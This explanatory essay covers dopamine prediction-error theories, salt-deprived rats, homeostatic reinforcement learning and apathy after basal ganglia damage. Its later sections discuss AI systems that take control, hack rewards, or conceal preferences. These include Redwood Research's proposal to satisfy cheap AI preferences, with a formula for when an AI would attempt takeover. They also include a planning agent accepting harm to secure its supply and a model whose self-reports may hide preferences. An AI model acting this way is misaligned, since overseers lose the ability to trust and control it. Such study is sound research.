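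In this account, the ramp is a useful error because it lets the fast system train the slow one. The reviewers liked the account's simplicity but doubted that it was needed for all the data. They pointed out that earlier temporal-difference models could reproduce the teleport results. The evidence on whether ramps fade with training is also mixed. One study found that ramps shrank with training, while another found that they developed over several days of training. In most of its simulations, the model also requires the fast system to learn 50 times faster than the slow one. At that speed, a single reward moves the fast system's estimate of the goal halfway to its new value, so the size of a ramp should depend heavily on the previous trial. One reviewer noted that existing recordings could test this.

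Other explanations of ramps keep the prediction error but change the conditions under which it is computed. Mikhael, Kim and colleagues (2022) attribute ramps to sensory feedback that makes an animal more certain of its position as it moves. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025) explores the possibility that learned values decay. If the tone in the worked example lost a tenth of its value after every trial, the value would settle at about 0.82, and a fully familiar reward would still produce an error of about 0.18. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, connect ramps to the backward-looking theory and find that ramps depend on the timescales of the task. Ramps are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the error theory, but they don't yet show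 which theory should replace it.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

Most neuroscientists match dopamine to δ, the reward prediction error, in the formula V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine behaves more like α, the learning rate. On their account, dopamine controls how much an animal learns from a trial, while some other signal determines what it learns.

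In one experiment, thirsty mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended. The water came whatever the mice did, but they gradually learned to collect it faster, partly by starting to lick before it arrived. The nine mice differed a good deal in how strongly their dopamine responded to water in the first 100 trials. The mice with the largest responses ended up preparing less for the water and collecting it more slowly, though they should have learned the most if those responses were the teaching error.

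Coddington and colleagues built a model that learns actions directly, without first learning values. It compares how quickly the mouse collected the water with how quickly the mouse expected to, and a dopamine-like signal sets the learning rate that multiplies the resulting correction. If a trial goes slightly worse than expected, with an error of −0.2, a learning rate of 0.1 changes behaviour by −0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the rate, the change is −0.04, so the mouse's behaviour shifts further away from what it just did.

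This predicts that extra dopamine on trials where a mouse has already licked in anticipation should weaken the habit of licking early, while extra dopamine on trials without early licking should strengthen it. A mouse that has already licked is close to its best, so chance variation will mostly make the trial worse than expected. If dopamine simply rewarded whatever came before it, boosting it after early licking should strengthen the habit.

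The researchers roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to water. In five mice they did this only after early licking, and in six others only when there had been no early licking. The first group ended up doing less early licking than the second. Their dopamine response to the tone was also much smaller, at 0.3 standardised units compared with 2.6 in the second group.

A much stronger and longer stimulation, again after early licking, had the opposite effect and increased it. In another experiment by Coddington and colleagues, a light flash came before artificial dopamine release. After five days, mice that had received oversized releases showed a dopamine response to the flash, but mice that had received roughly natural ones did not. Coddington and colleagues say that stimulation three to five times stronger than natural dopamine activity is common in the field, so some experiments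 that seemed to show dopamine teaching value may instead have shown the effects of unnaturally large doses.

The groups were small, and the mice had little to do except lick, so the result needs repeating in tasks with real choices. It also doesn't map easily onto the usual division between actor and critic, because Coddington and colleagues place the ventral striatum in the actor, whereas the standard mapping makes it the critic.

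### An error with no value in it

The prediction-error theory also assumes that the predictions concern reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sensory preconditioning, in which an animal first learns that one neutral cue is followed by another, and only later that the second cue leads to food. Dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as the food. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments that triggered dopamine artificially while rats learned. The rats linked the cues to the events that followed them, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Dopamine seems able to help an animal learn how events are related before those events matter to it.

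Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report a dopamine signal even less related to reward. They trained mice to go to a port on the left or right, depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with rewards and dipped when they failed to come, much as the standard theory predicts. In the tail, at the back of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to reward.

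The researchers interpret this as an action prediction error:

error = action taken − action predicted

Suppose a mouse that was equally likely to go left or right goes left on hearing a high tone. If the action counts as 1 and the prediction was 0.5, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction rises to 0.75, and after another left turn to 0.875. These are the same numbers as in the worked example, but here the mouse becomes more likely to go left because it went left before, and the calculation doesn't include water.

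Several findings support this interpretation. The signal shrank as mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how they moved. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that mice made a familiar movement after an unfamiliar cue. It didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than usual. When the researchers triggered dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a mouse chose, the mouse gradually became more likely to make that choice after similar sounds. Triggering it when the outcome arrived didn't have this effect. The stimulation also didn't make mice seek out or avoid the place where they received it, so it apparently taught them to repeat an action without making anything attractive.

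There are reasons for caution. The researchers excluded eight mice because early recordings showed responses to reward, which they believed meant the probes had missed the tail. They checked six of the eight by imaging their brains. Excluding the mice was sensible, but it selects for the result that the tail ignores reward. Other laboratories have also found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as a puff of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw this in their own mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

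In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a program with only the action error, which strengthens repeated choices, never learned the task and kept choosing left and right at random. A program with a reward error learned, and one with both learned faster, because once reward had made the right choice common, repetition strengthened it. The mice showed a similar shift. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early on, but began to affect choices once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right.

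A defender of the reward theory might try to explain this signal within the theory instead of giving it a separate role. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* proposes that dopamine serves a combined objective, reward minus a penalty for departing from default behaviour. If the usual port gives 6 drops, the other gives 7, and the penalty for switching is equivalent to 2 drops, the mouse stays with the usual port. This would explain some of what happens in the tail while the whole system still maximises a single quantity.

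### The drives that each signal could build

If dopamine signals a reward prediction error, it can spread wanting from one thing to another, but it can't create the initial wanting. The tone became valuable only because water was already a reward. A drive acquired this way should also fade when the rewards stop, as the tone's value did after trial 4. Researchers could test for the same pattern in an AI agent with a critic by withholding the reward during further training and checking whether the agent's value estimates and its pursuit of the cue decline together. This test wouldn't apply directly to systems trained without a critic.

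On the backward-looking account, much of what looks like a drive towards a cue would be knowledge of what causes something important. Behaviour would then depend heavily on which events the brain treats as important, and rare rewards could have a large influence. An animal that has encountered a food only a few times, at long intervals, could pursue it as strongly as one that has encountered it every day.

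On the learning-rate account, a large dopamine response doesn't imply a strong drive. The mice with the biggest early responses to water became the least prepared for it. Coddington and colleagues also found that extra dopamine at the tone didn't make mice lick more on the same trial, though they allow that it might in other settings, and there is separate evidence that wanting can change without new learning. It would be a similar mistake to assume that an AI system must want whatever happened in the episodes that changed its network most, since the size of an update doesn't show its direction.

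The value-free signal makes it hardest to infer goals from behaviour. A trained mouse that goes left at every high tone looks as if it wants the water on the left. If the tail of its striatum is in control, the mouse might keep going left after the water has stopped, or after it has drunk its fill. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that associations in the equivalent region of the primate brain can last more than 100 days without reinforcement. They also point out that such habits usually begin with actions that did bring rewards, so a habit can preserve a choice that was once worth making. But the habit doesn't preserve the reason for the choice, and it won't help the mouse find another route to the water if someone blocks the left port.

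Much of the training of language models has this form. When a network learns to imitate text, the correction for each word is the difference between the word that came next and the probability the network gave it. As with the action prediction error, the calculation includes no reward. The network may still contain more than habits, since imitating people who pursue goals may require representing those goals. But repeated behaviour is weak evidence of a drive in both brains and networks. A better test is to change what the behaviour leads to, or make the outcome worthless, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

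## Salt-deprived rats and drives that depend on the body's state

Very salty water disgusts a healthy rat, but a sodium-deprived rat drinks it eagerly. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) investigated how a sodium-deprived rat reacts to a signal for salt that it has only ever associated with something unpleasant.

### A lever that meant salt

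The researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever appeared with a distinctive sound, and a tube then squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

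After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. The rats had never been in this state. The next day, the salt lever came out but no salt followed. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever much as before and still ignored the third lever, so general excitement doesn't explain the change.

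The researchers let the rats taste the salt again only afterwards. Tongue movements that indicate pleasure were 40 times more frequent than on any earlier day. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever. Their latest experience of the 9% solution had been pleasant, so it would not explain this change. But they had been free to drink salt water while they recovered, so they could have learned something about salt then.

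In separate rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. Seeing the salt lever while short of sodium raised Fos by about 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, and by over 450% in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Sodium deficiency alone had smaller effects in fewer places. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons' responses to salt depended on the animal's sodium level, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. This suggests that dopamine there may not create the new attraction.

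### Why a stored value predicts avoidance

Under the temporal-difference rule, the lever should acquire a negative value in the same way that the tone before sugar water acquired a positive one. If the salt counts as a reward of −1 and the learning rate is the same, the lever's value is −0.875 after three trials. The rat learns nothing about the lever from the injection, so the value is still −0.875 the next day, and the rat should back away. Trials without salt would bring the value closer to zero but never above it. The value could become positive only if the rat tasted the salt and enjoyed it.

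Even if the rat stored a separate value for the lever in each state of the body, it has never encountered the lever while short of sodium. It would have to generalise from its other experiences, and every earlier encounter with this lever ended in disgust.

Byrnes suggests a possible resolution in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). Ordinary rat food is probably a little salty, and the rats may have been slightly short of sodium now and then, so they could have learned from meals that salt is good when they are short of it. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he considers it worth checking, which researchers could do by controlling the rats' sodium levels from birth.

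### Recomputing the pull of a cue

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with incentive salience, Berridge's term for a cue's pull on behaviour, which he distinguishes from pleasure and learned value. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s, Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivating power of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Toates added that this power depends on the body's current state, so the smell of food attracts an animal more when it is hungry.

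Robinson and Berridge use a formula that, in simplified form, is

incentive salience = r + log κ + γV(s′)

where r is what the animal has learned about the cue, κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain and body, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of what comes next. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −1, V(s′) is zero and sodium deficiency raises κ to 10, the result is −1 + 2.3, or 1.3. The addition is important, because multiplying −1 by any positive number would leave it negative.

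The formula describes the change of sign better than it explains it. If κ rose for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would also have gained 2.3, yet the rats ignored it. Something must apply the change only to cues for salt. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats need a memory of the salty taste, distinct from any memory of how pleasant or unpleasant it was. This sensory memory seems to explain much of the change of sign.

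The experiment also doesn't cleanly separate wanting from pleasure. Over 80% of the rats made pleased facial movements towards the end of the lever's appearance, before they had tasted any salt. The earlier work behind the formula, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, notes that sodium deficiency would increase both "wanting" and "liking". The salt result is also compatible with Edmund Rolls's rival theory, described in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, in which a single goal specified by genes accounts for both.

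### A planner, or an innate rule about salt

Perhaps the rat plans by imagining the salt when it sees the lever and working out that salt would now be good. Whether it can do this depends on where its planner gets the rewards for imagined outcomes. The game-playing program MuZero learns to predict rewards from past rewards, so in the rat's position it would predict that salt is bad. AlphaZero, an earlier program, can check an imagined position against the actual rules of the game. Similarly, a rat that could check imagined salt against its brain's actual reward system would know at once that salt had become good.

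Byrnes considered this possibility in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) and found it implausible. The brain's reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and, he believes, calculations involving millions of neurons. He couldn't see how the brain would reproduce all of that for an imaginary situation.

He proposed instead that reward depends partly on what the animal is thinking. An innate circuit outside the cortex receives a signal when the cortex expects a salty taste. If sodium is low, the circuit rewards that expectation, and the rat pursues whatever prompted the expectation. Because the rat could learn about levers for itself, evolution would only have to supply a rule about salt.

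The difficulty is explaining how the signal reaches the circuit. Byrnes suggested that the cortex might have a ready-made output for its prediction of each sense, but knew of no independent evidence for one. He also considered whether the cortex learns to signal salt because it is rewarded for doing so. He doubted this because the cortex could learn to signal salt whenever sodium was low, whether or not it predicted any, which would be a form of reward hacking. He preferred the idea that a separate system learns from the actual taste of salt which patterns of cortical activity come before it.

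Commenters found a flaw in the original version, which rewarded the thought of salt itself. Byrnes changed the proposal so that the circuit rewards a rise in the expectation of salt and penalises a fall. Dwelling on the idea would then bring no further reward. He later marked the whole essay as deprecated, but his 2024 replacement keeps the innate rule.

Byrnes had also written that the genome succeeded in installing the goal of eating salt when deprived. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* that natural selection had favoured only genetic fitness, of which a rat has no concept. He argued that the rat got complicated machinery, which looks like a simple goal to humans because they share it. Byrnes replied that he was comparing the genome to a programmer who writes a reward system for a learning algorithm, whereas Yudkowsky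 was comparing evolution to a training process that produces the whole agent. Both comparisons seem fair. A programmer could try to copy the salt rule, but a developer who only trains for good results has no assurance that anything like it will develop.

### When rats fail to adjust

Rats don't always adapt so quickly. Byrnes contrasts the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. These rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, but others that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. Rats apparently need to taste sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good for thirst. This is evidence against a planner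 with direct access to the brain's reward system, since such a planner would not need that experience.

Byrnes thinks the difference lies partly in timing. In his account, a prediction about the body, such as an expectation of salt, extends only a few seconds or steps ahead, while a general estimate of value extends much further. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, until the salt arrived. To get sugar water, the rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

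Balleine came across evidence for this by accident. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when they were full, but they didn't open the flap to get the food. The smell of food behind the flap might explain why being full changed only this last step, but a more systematic experiment in 1995 also found that tasting the food in the new state mattered less for actions with almost immediate results.

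Another experiment, by Dickinson and Nicholas in 1983, shows how easily a drive can look more precise than it is. For some rats, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water. For others, it opened a door to plain water, and the salt-water door occasionally opened by itself. When the researchers later made the rats short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often. How much they pressed depended on how much they needed salt and how often they had tasted it there, but not on whether pressing had ever produced it. Byrnes suggests that the cage reminded the rats of salt, which made them eager to do something, and the lever was an obvious thing to try.

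Long practice can make an action independent of whether the animal wants its result. In an outcome devaluation experiment, researchers train an animal to work for a food, then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. They then test whether the animal still works when no food arrives. An animal that acts for the sake of the food should stop. But Adams showed in 1982 that after extensive training, rats may keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Byrnes's explanation is that value has moved from the food to the pressing itself, so the rat can press without thinking of food, much as a person can walk to the shelf where the sweets are kept and wonder why they went there.

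A single devaluation test can therefore mislead, because the full rat seemed to still want food when judged by the lever but not when judged by the flap. The same could be true of an AI agent that performs a long task, so researchers who make its goal worthless should check its behavior at several steps.

### Reward as a return to a set point

Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the body's needs. Each need has a set point, an ideal level of something such as glucose, temperature or sodium. They define drive as the distance from the set point, and reward as the reduction in that distance:

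reward = D(level before) − D(level after)

Suppose the set point for sodium is 10, D is the squared distance from it, and the animal takes a dose of 3.

| Level before | D before | Level after | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 8.5 | 2.25 | 11.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 13 | 9 | −9 |

The same dose of salt is very rewarding to a deprived animal and unpleasant to one that has enough. This explains why the taste changes from bad to good, but not why the rats approached the lever before tasting the salt again. A critic that stored past rewards would still value the lever at −9. The rat instead needs to remember that the lever brings a dose of 3 and work out what that dose is worth at its current salt level, which raises the lever's value from −9 to 27.

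Other researchers have used similar ideas to model sodium appetite. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive of this sort to a standard learning agent. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a model of the basal ganglia in which the body's state affects which action is selected.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent that maximises these rewards will keep its body as close as possible to the set points over time, as long as it discounts the future. Without discounting, the route wouldn't matter. An agent whose state goes straight from 4 to 10 earns 36. If its state first falls to 0, it loses 64 and then gains 100 on the way to 10, for the same total of 36. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gain is worth 90 and the detour totals 26, so the agent prefers the direct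 route.

Needs also interact. For their model to fit several known facts about animals, Keramati and Gutkin combine needs in a way that makes an unrelated need reduce the value of a reward. One version that gives the squared distance for a single need is

D = √(a⁴ + b⁴)

where a and b are the distances from two set points. If an animal's food level is 6 below its set point and it isn't thirsty, a dose of 3 is worth 27, as before. If its water level is also 6 too low, the same food is worth only about 14. Giving the animal water would nearly double the value of food.

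The drive can also act before the body departs from its normal state. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, researchers gave animals daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and presented a cue before each one. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had begun to compensate for the drop the alcohol would have caused.

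### Putting motivation into artificial agents

*Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) describes a network by Shuvaev and colleagues that receives its current motivation as an input, along with its situation. This lets the network use the same knowledge for different goals. An agent that learned separate sets of actions for eating, drinking, playing and sleeping would have to learn about the same world four times.

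The team compared the network with recordings from the ventral pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia where Robinson and Berridge also saw strong activity in their salt-deprived rats. One group of neurons there encodes the drive to approach rewards, and another the drive to avoid threats. The network developed a similar division, but any agent with both things to seek and things to avoid needs some way to tell them apart. The similarity is also limited to how the two systems use motivations, since the network does not generate its own needs as a body does. A harder test, based on the salt experiment, would be to leave one motivation out of training entirely, then switch it on and see whether the agent acts sensibly the first time.

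Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, see promise in agents that calculate their rewards from an internal state. Such an agent could learn to meet several needs at once without a reward defined from outside its body. But someone still has to choose the set points and how to measure the distance from them, just as the designers of the foraging robot chose how its hunger rose and how much it mattered.

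Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, tries to do without even that. He proposes pairing a language model, which would work out how to do things, with a small adaptive "id" that would determine what to continue, stop or change. His experiment tests only whether a very simple controller could acquire useful direction without instructions. A controller with 20 adjustable numbers steered a simulated bot around a dish. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When a controller's lifetime ended, a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller replaced it in the same body. No controller received a reward or any information about its remaining lifetime.

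In the first world, the surviving controllers pushed steadily backwards instead of learning to sense food. The push kept the bot too slow to turn and, together with a weak built-in command that steered towards the food's estimated position, left it just inside the feeding area. In the second world that estimate was out of date, and controllers that used local signals did better. In three runs, they kept the bot near food 68%, 74% and 86% of the time, against 41% for the best constant push. In the third world, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food signals halfway through. Controllers that could no longer change fell below 1%, while populations that kept changing recovered in all three runs.

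This shows that selection can produce useful behaviour, or an exploit, without a reward for that behaviour. Shkolnikov acknowledges that longer survival still acts as a measure of fitness for the population. He did not test planning, self-preservation, memory that lasts between tasks, or a language model connected to an id. The controllers also lack a drive like the rats', because nothing like hunger rises and falls within them. When the signals changed, the population adapted by replacing its members, whereas each rat changed its own behaviour at once, using a rule that selection had presumably built into its ancestors.

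### Satisfying cheap preferences

If some AI preferences resemble hunger, developers might be able to make a system safer by satisfying them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is based on this idea. For example, if an AI wants a high score for its work, developers could guarantee it one as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for doing the task well. Most people will steal if they have no other way to eat, and the proposal is meant to keep AI systems out of a similar position.

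To set the payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed outcome and, say, a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. They would adjust the guarantee until the AI was roughly indifferent. In theory, an AI with only cheap preferences would then try to take control only if

chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that developers will keep paying

If the AI were 90% confident in the developers, it would need a chance of about 89%, but if it were only 50% confident, it would need just under 50%. The scheme therefore depends heavily on whether the AI believes the promise.

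Redwood Research also acknowledges that a satisfied AI might put in less effort, which developers could test for, and that it might have more ambitious goals, such as gaining long-term power. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is dangerous, satisfying the easy part leaves the dangerous part to drive its behavior, although the AI would still lose what developers provide if they caught it misbehaving. Similarly, in Keramati and Gutkin's model, relieving thirst makes food more attractive. Redwood Research does not expect the approach to work for an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity and confident that it could take over.

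It may also be hard to find out what an AI wants. When an author at Redwood Research tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a charity donation, and in the other it rejected both options. The model's private reasoning in one attempt suggested that it regarded hidden preferences as unwelcome, so its denial is hard to interpret. Researchers could study the rats' drive without relying on self-reports, because the rats' behaviour changed when their sodium levels did.

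Satisfying a preference should reduce only the behaviour that still depends on it. In the devaluation experiments, overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Similarly, an AI that learned during training to exploit flaws in the programs that score its work (reward hacking) might continue out of habit after developers guarantee its score. Developers could check whether reward hacking falls when the guarantee begins.

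### Is a bounded drive safer?

An agent that earns one point for every unit of sodium always gains from having more, whereas an agent with a set point of 10 units gains nothing beyond 10 and so has no direct reason to collect more. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the agent harmless.

A bounded drive can be very strong when the agent is deprived. In the squared-distance example, a dose of 3 is worth 27 at level 4 and 51 at level 0. An agent that is safe when satisfied could behave very differently if its supply failed. Testing it only in comfortable conditions would miss that danger.

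An agent that plans ahead may also want to control its supply while it still has enough. Suppose it sits at its set point, but each day there is a 1% chance that it will spend that day at level 4. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 36, or 0.36 a day. Eliminating this risk is therefore worth 0.36 ÷ (1 − γ) to the agent, where γ is its daily discount factor. That comes to 36 if γ is 0.99 and 360 if γ is 0.999. An agent that cares more about the distant future will therefore accept or cause more trouble to protect the same modest need.

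In the same calculation, a more reliable supply makes perfect security less valuable. If the daily risk falls from 1% to 0.01%, perfect security is worth only 0.36 to the first agent and 3.6 to the second. An agent with an unbounded drive would still gain from taking more, however reliable its supply. A bounded drive is therefore safer mainly when the agent can count on its need being met, doesn't look too far ahead, and has no other drive that would take over.

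## People who lose or gain drives when the basal ganglia change

A change in their bodies made the salt-deprived rats seek something they had always avoided. In people, changes to the basal ganglia can have effects at least as large. Two small strokes can take away nearly all of a person's motivation, and a drug for Parkinson's disease can turn someone with no history of gambling into a compulsive gambler.

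Athymhormia is a loss of self-generated motivation that largely spares intelligence and usually follows damage to the basal ganglia. The French psychiatrists Maurice Dide and Paul Guiraud coined the word in 1922, from Greek roots for feeling and impulse, to describe patients with what other doctors were starting to call schizophrenia. Habib and his colleague Michel Poncet revived it in 1988 to describe two men with brain damage (Habib, 2004, *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*).

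### A police officer and a professor

The first man was a retired police officer of 64 who had become almost completely inactive over two or three weeks. He made no plans and showed no concern about his own condition or his relatives. He never asked for food, even after going more than 24 hours without eating, and he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. Whenever doctors asked what he was thinking about, he said he had no thoughts.

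The second was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and enjoyed gardening, reading and good food. Within a few weeks he had lost interest in all of it. He told his doctors that he had no appetite and ate only "by principle". He could still do some of his teaching by routine, and he went to board meetings but never spoke first.

Habib followed the professor for more than seven years, and in that time the professor never began a conversation. He sat silent and motionless in front of the neurologist until the first question, then answered briefly and sensibly. If the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he said he had been thinking of nothing. It's hard to know how literally to take this, since a patient who volunteers nothing might also make little effort to describe his thoughts.

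Neither man reported sadness or anxiety, so Habib did not think they were depressed. The professor's memory was intact and he still did well on most intellectual tests, but he struggled with the Wisconsin card sorting test. In this test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and work out the current rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". He hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. The police officer also had some trouble with the test. Unlike most tests, in which people are told what to do, this one requires them to try out their own ideas.

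Scans showed small strokes on both sides of the brain. In the professor, they had mainly damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. His frontal cortex looked normal, and the police officer's had normal blood flow.

### Damage at other points in the loop

A few years earlier, the Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane had described similar patients with damage to the globus pallidus. One had fallen ill after a wasp sting and another after carbon monoxide poisoning. Laplane called their condition a loss of psychic self-activation. Some of these patients also had compulsions, such as a need to keep counting until they reached a multiple of nine.

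Carbon monoxide had also injured a 19-year-old woman in Corsica. Her parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning to rest before coming home, and found her there after sunset. On another day they found her badly sunburnt on the beach, where she had stayed in place as the shade of her umbrella moved away. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, which appears to describe the same woman, reports that she felt the heat but made no effort to get out of it.

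The same behaviour can follow damage to the thalamus, the relay to the cortex. After two small strokes there, a 58-year-old travelling salesman lost all concern for his business. He got up and dressed when someone encouraged him, then went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day. The strokes also impaired his memory and reasoning. These recovered over the following year, but his motivation did not. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes another patient whose cognition and motivation did not recover together.

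Habib concludes that motivation depends on the limbic loop. This loop runs from the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in emotion, through the lower parts of the striatum and pallidum to the thalamus and back. He predicts that damage that breaks the loop on both sides of the brain, at any point, will cause athymhormia. One of his patients developed athymhormia only after a second stroke. The first stroke was in the right caudate, and the second, several years later, was in the white matter of the left frontal lobe.

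The rule that damage must be on both sides may be too strict. In a series of 25 patients with strokes in the caudate, 15 had a marked lack of spontaneous activity, and some of them had damage on only one side. Habib suggests that such cases might be temporary. The evidence also comes from few patients, and doctors are more likely to write up striking cases. But similar behaviour after damage to each of four connected areas is good evidence that a circuit is involved rather than a single area.

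### What prompting can and cannot restore

Mr. M was an active man until he dived into his swimming pool one day, took a few strokes and stopped. He sank to the bottom, realised that he was drowning, and knew that a few kicks would save him. He did nothing until he saw his daughter diving in to rescue him, and then he swam up by himself. Over the next few weeks his family had to tell him to eat, dress and wash. His wife said he would have starved without her. Doctors found two large tumours, one of them pressing on his basal ganglia. Large tumours can disturb much else in the brain, so his case is weaker evidence about anatomy than the small strokes are, but it shows that a person can know how to save his own life and still not act.

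According to Scientific American, people like Mr. M can carry out complex activities once someone encourages them, and they pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them. The article suggests that spoken words reach the frontal lobe by a route that bypasses the damage. The effect of the encouragement soon wears off, and Habib adds that prompting sometimes fails.

It is less clear whether these patients no longer find anything attractive, or still do but no longer act on it. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tested this with a hand grip. Patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain did well enough when told how hard to squeeze. In another task, a harder squeeze won them more money, but they didn't squeeze harder when larger sums were on offer. Yet their skin still responded to the money, with the slight changes in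 sweating that accompany emotion. The money apparently still registered as good but no longer affected their effort.

That fits Mr. M better than the professor, who said he had no appetite at all. Levy and Dubois (2006) offer a way to classify such differences in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*. They define apathy as a reduction in voluntary, goal-directed behaviour and divide it by what has gone wrong. In emotional-affective apathy, people can't connect feelings with what they are doing or about to do. In cognitive apathy, they have difficulty making plans. In auto-activation apathy, the most severe type, they can't start thoughts or actions by themselves but can still respond to other people. A patient may have more than one type, and an observer could not tell which just from seeing him sit in an armchair all day.

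Habib and Laplane also disagree about the mechanism. Laplane thought the basal ganglia act as a general activating system, and that damage leaves the frontal cortex underactive. Habib thinks the limbic loop has a more specific role, turning emotion into action. The police officer's normal frontal blood flow and the salesman's recovered intellect support Habib's view, although Laplane's team found mildly reduced frontal blood flow in their own patients.

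### A patient whose motivation came back

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes the most detailed test of a single patient. KD, a 41-year-old man, was sociable until strokes damaged the internal globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been keen on listening to music, but he never set up his music system after moving flat. His intelligence was normal and he wasn't depressed.

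In the researchers' main test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, then moved his eyes to a target as fast as he could. The prize was

reward = 150 × e^(−t/100) pence

where t is the time in milliseconds between the green light and the eye movement. Moving before the green light cost 10p. An ordinary reaction takes about 280 milliseconds and earns 9p. Someone who guesses when the light will change might move after 63 milliseconds and earn 80p. Healthy volunteers' guesses came too early about half the time, so a guess was worth roughly (80 − 10) ÷ 2, or 35p. Guessing paid much better than waiting, but it took initiative.

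A second test, which had no penalties, measured whether KD moved his eyes faster towards a side of the screen that paid money than towards a side that paid nothing.

| | Early eye movements | Average winnings | Speed advantage on the paying side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers, first session | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | None |
| KD on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
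| KD after four weeks off it | Back to about the first level | 14p | Not significant |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, began to work on KD within an hour of his first dose. Ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, helped him more. He talked more freely, took more interest in events and found a job, and his apathy score returned to the normal range.

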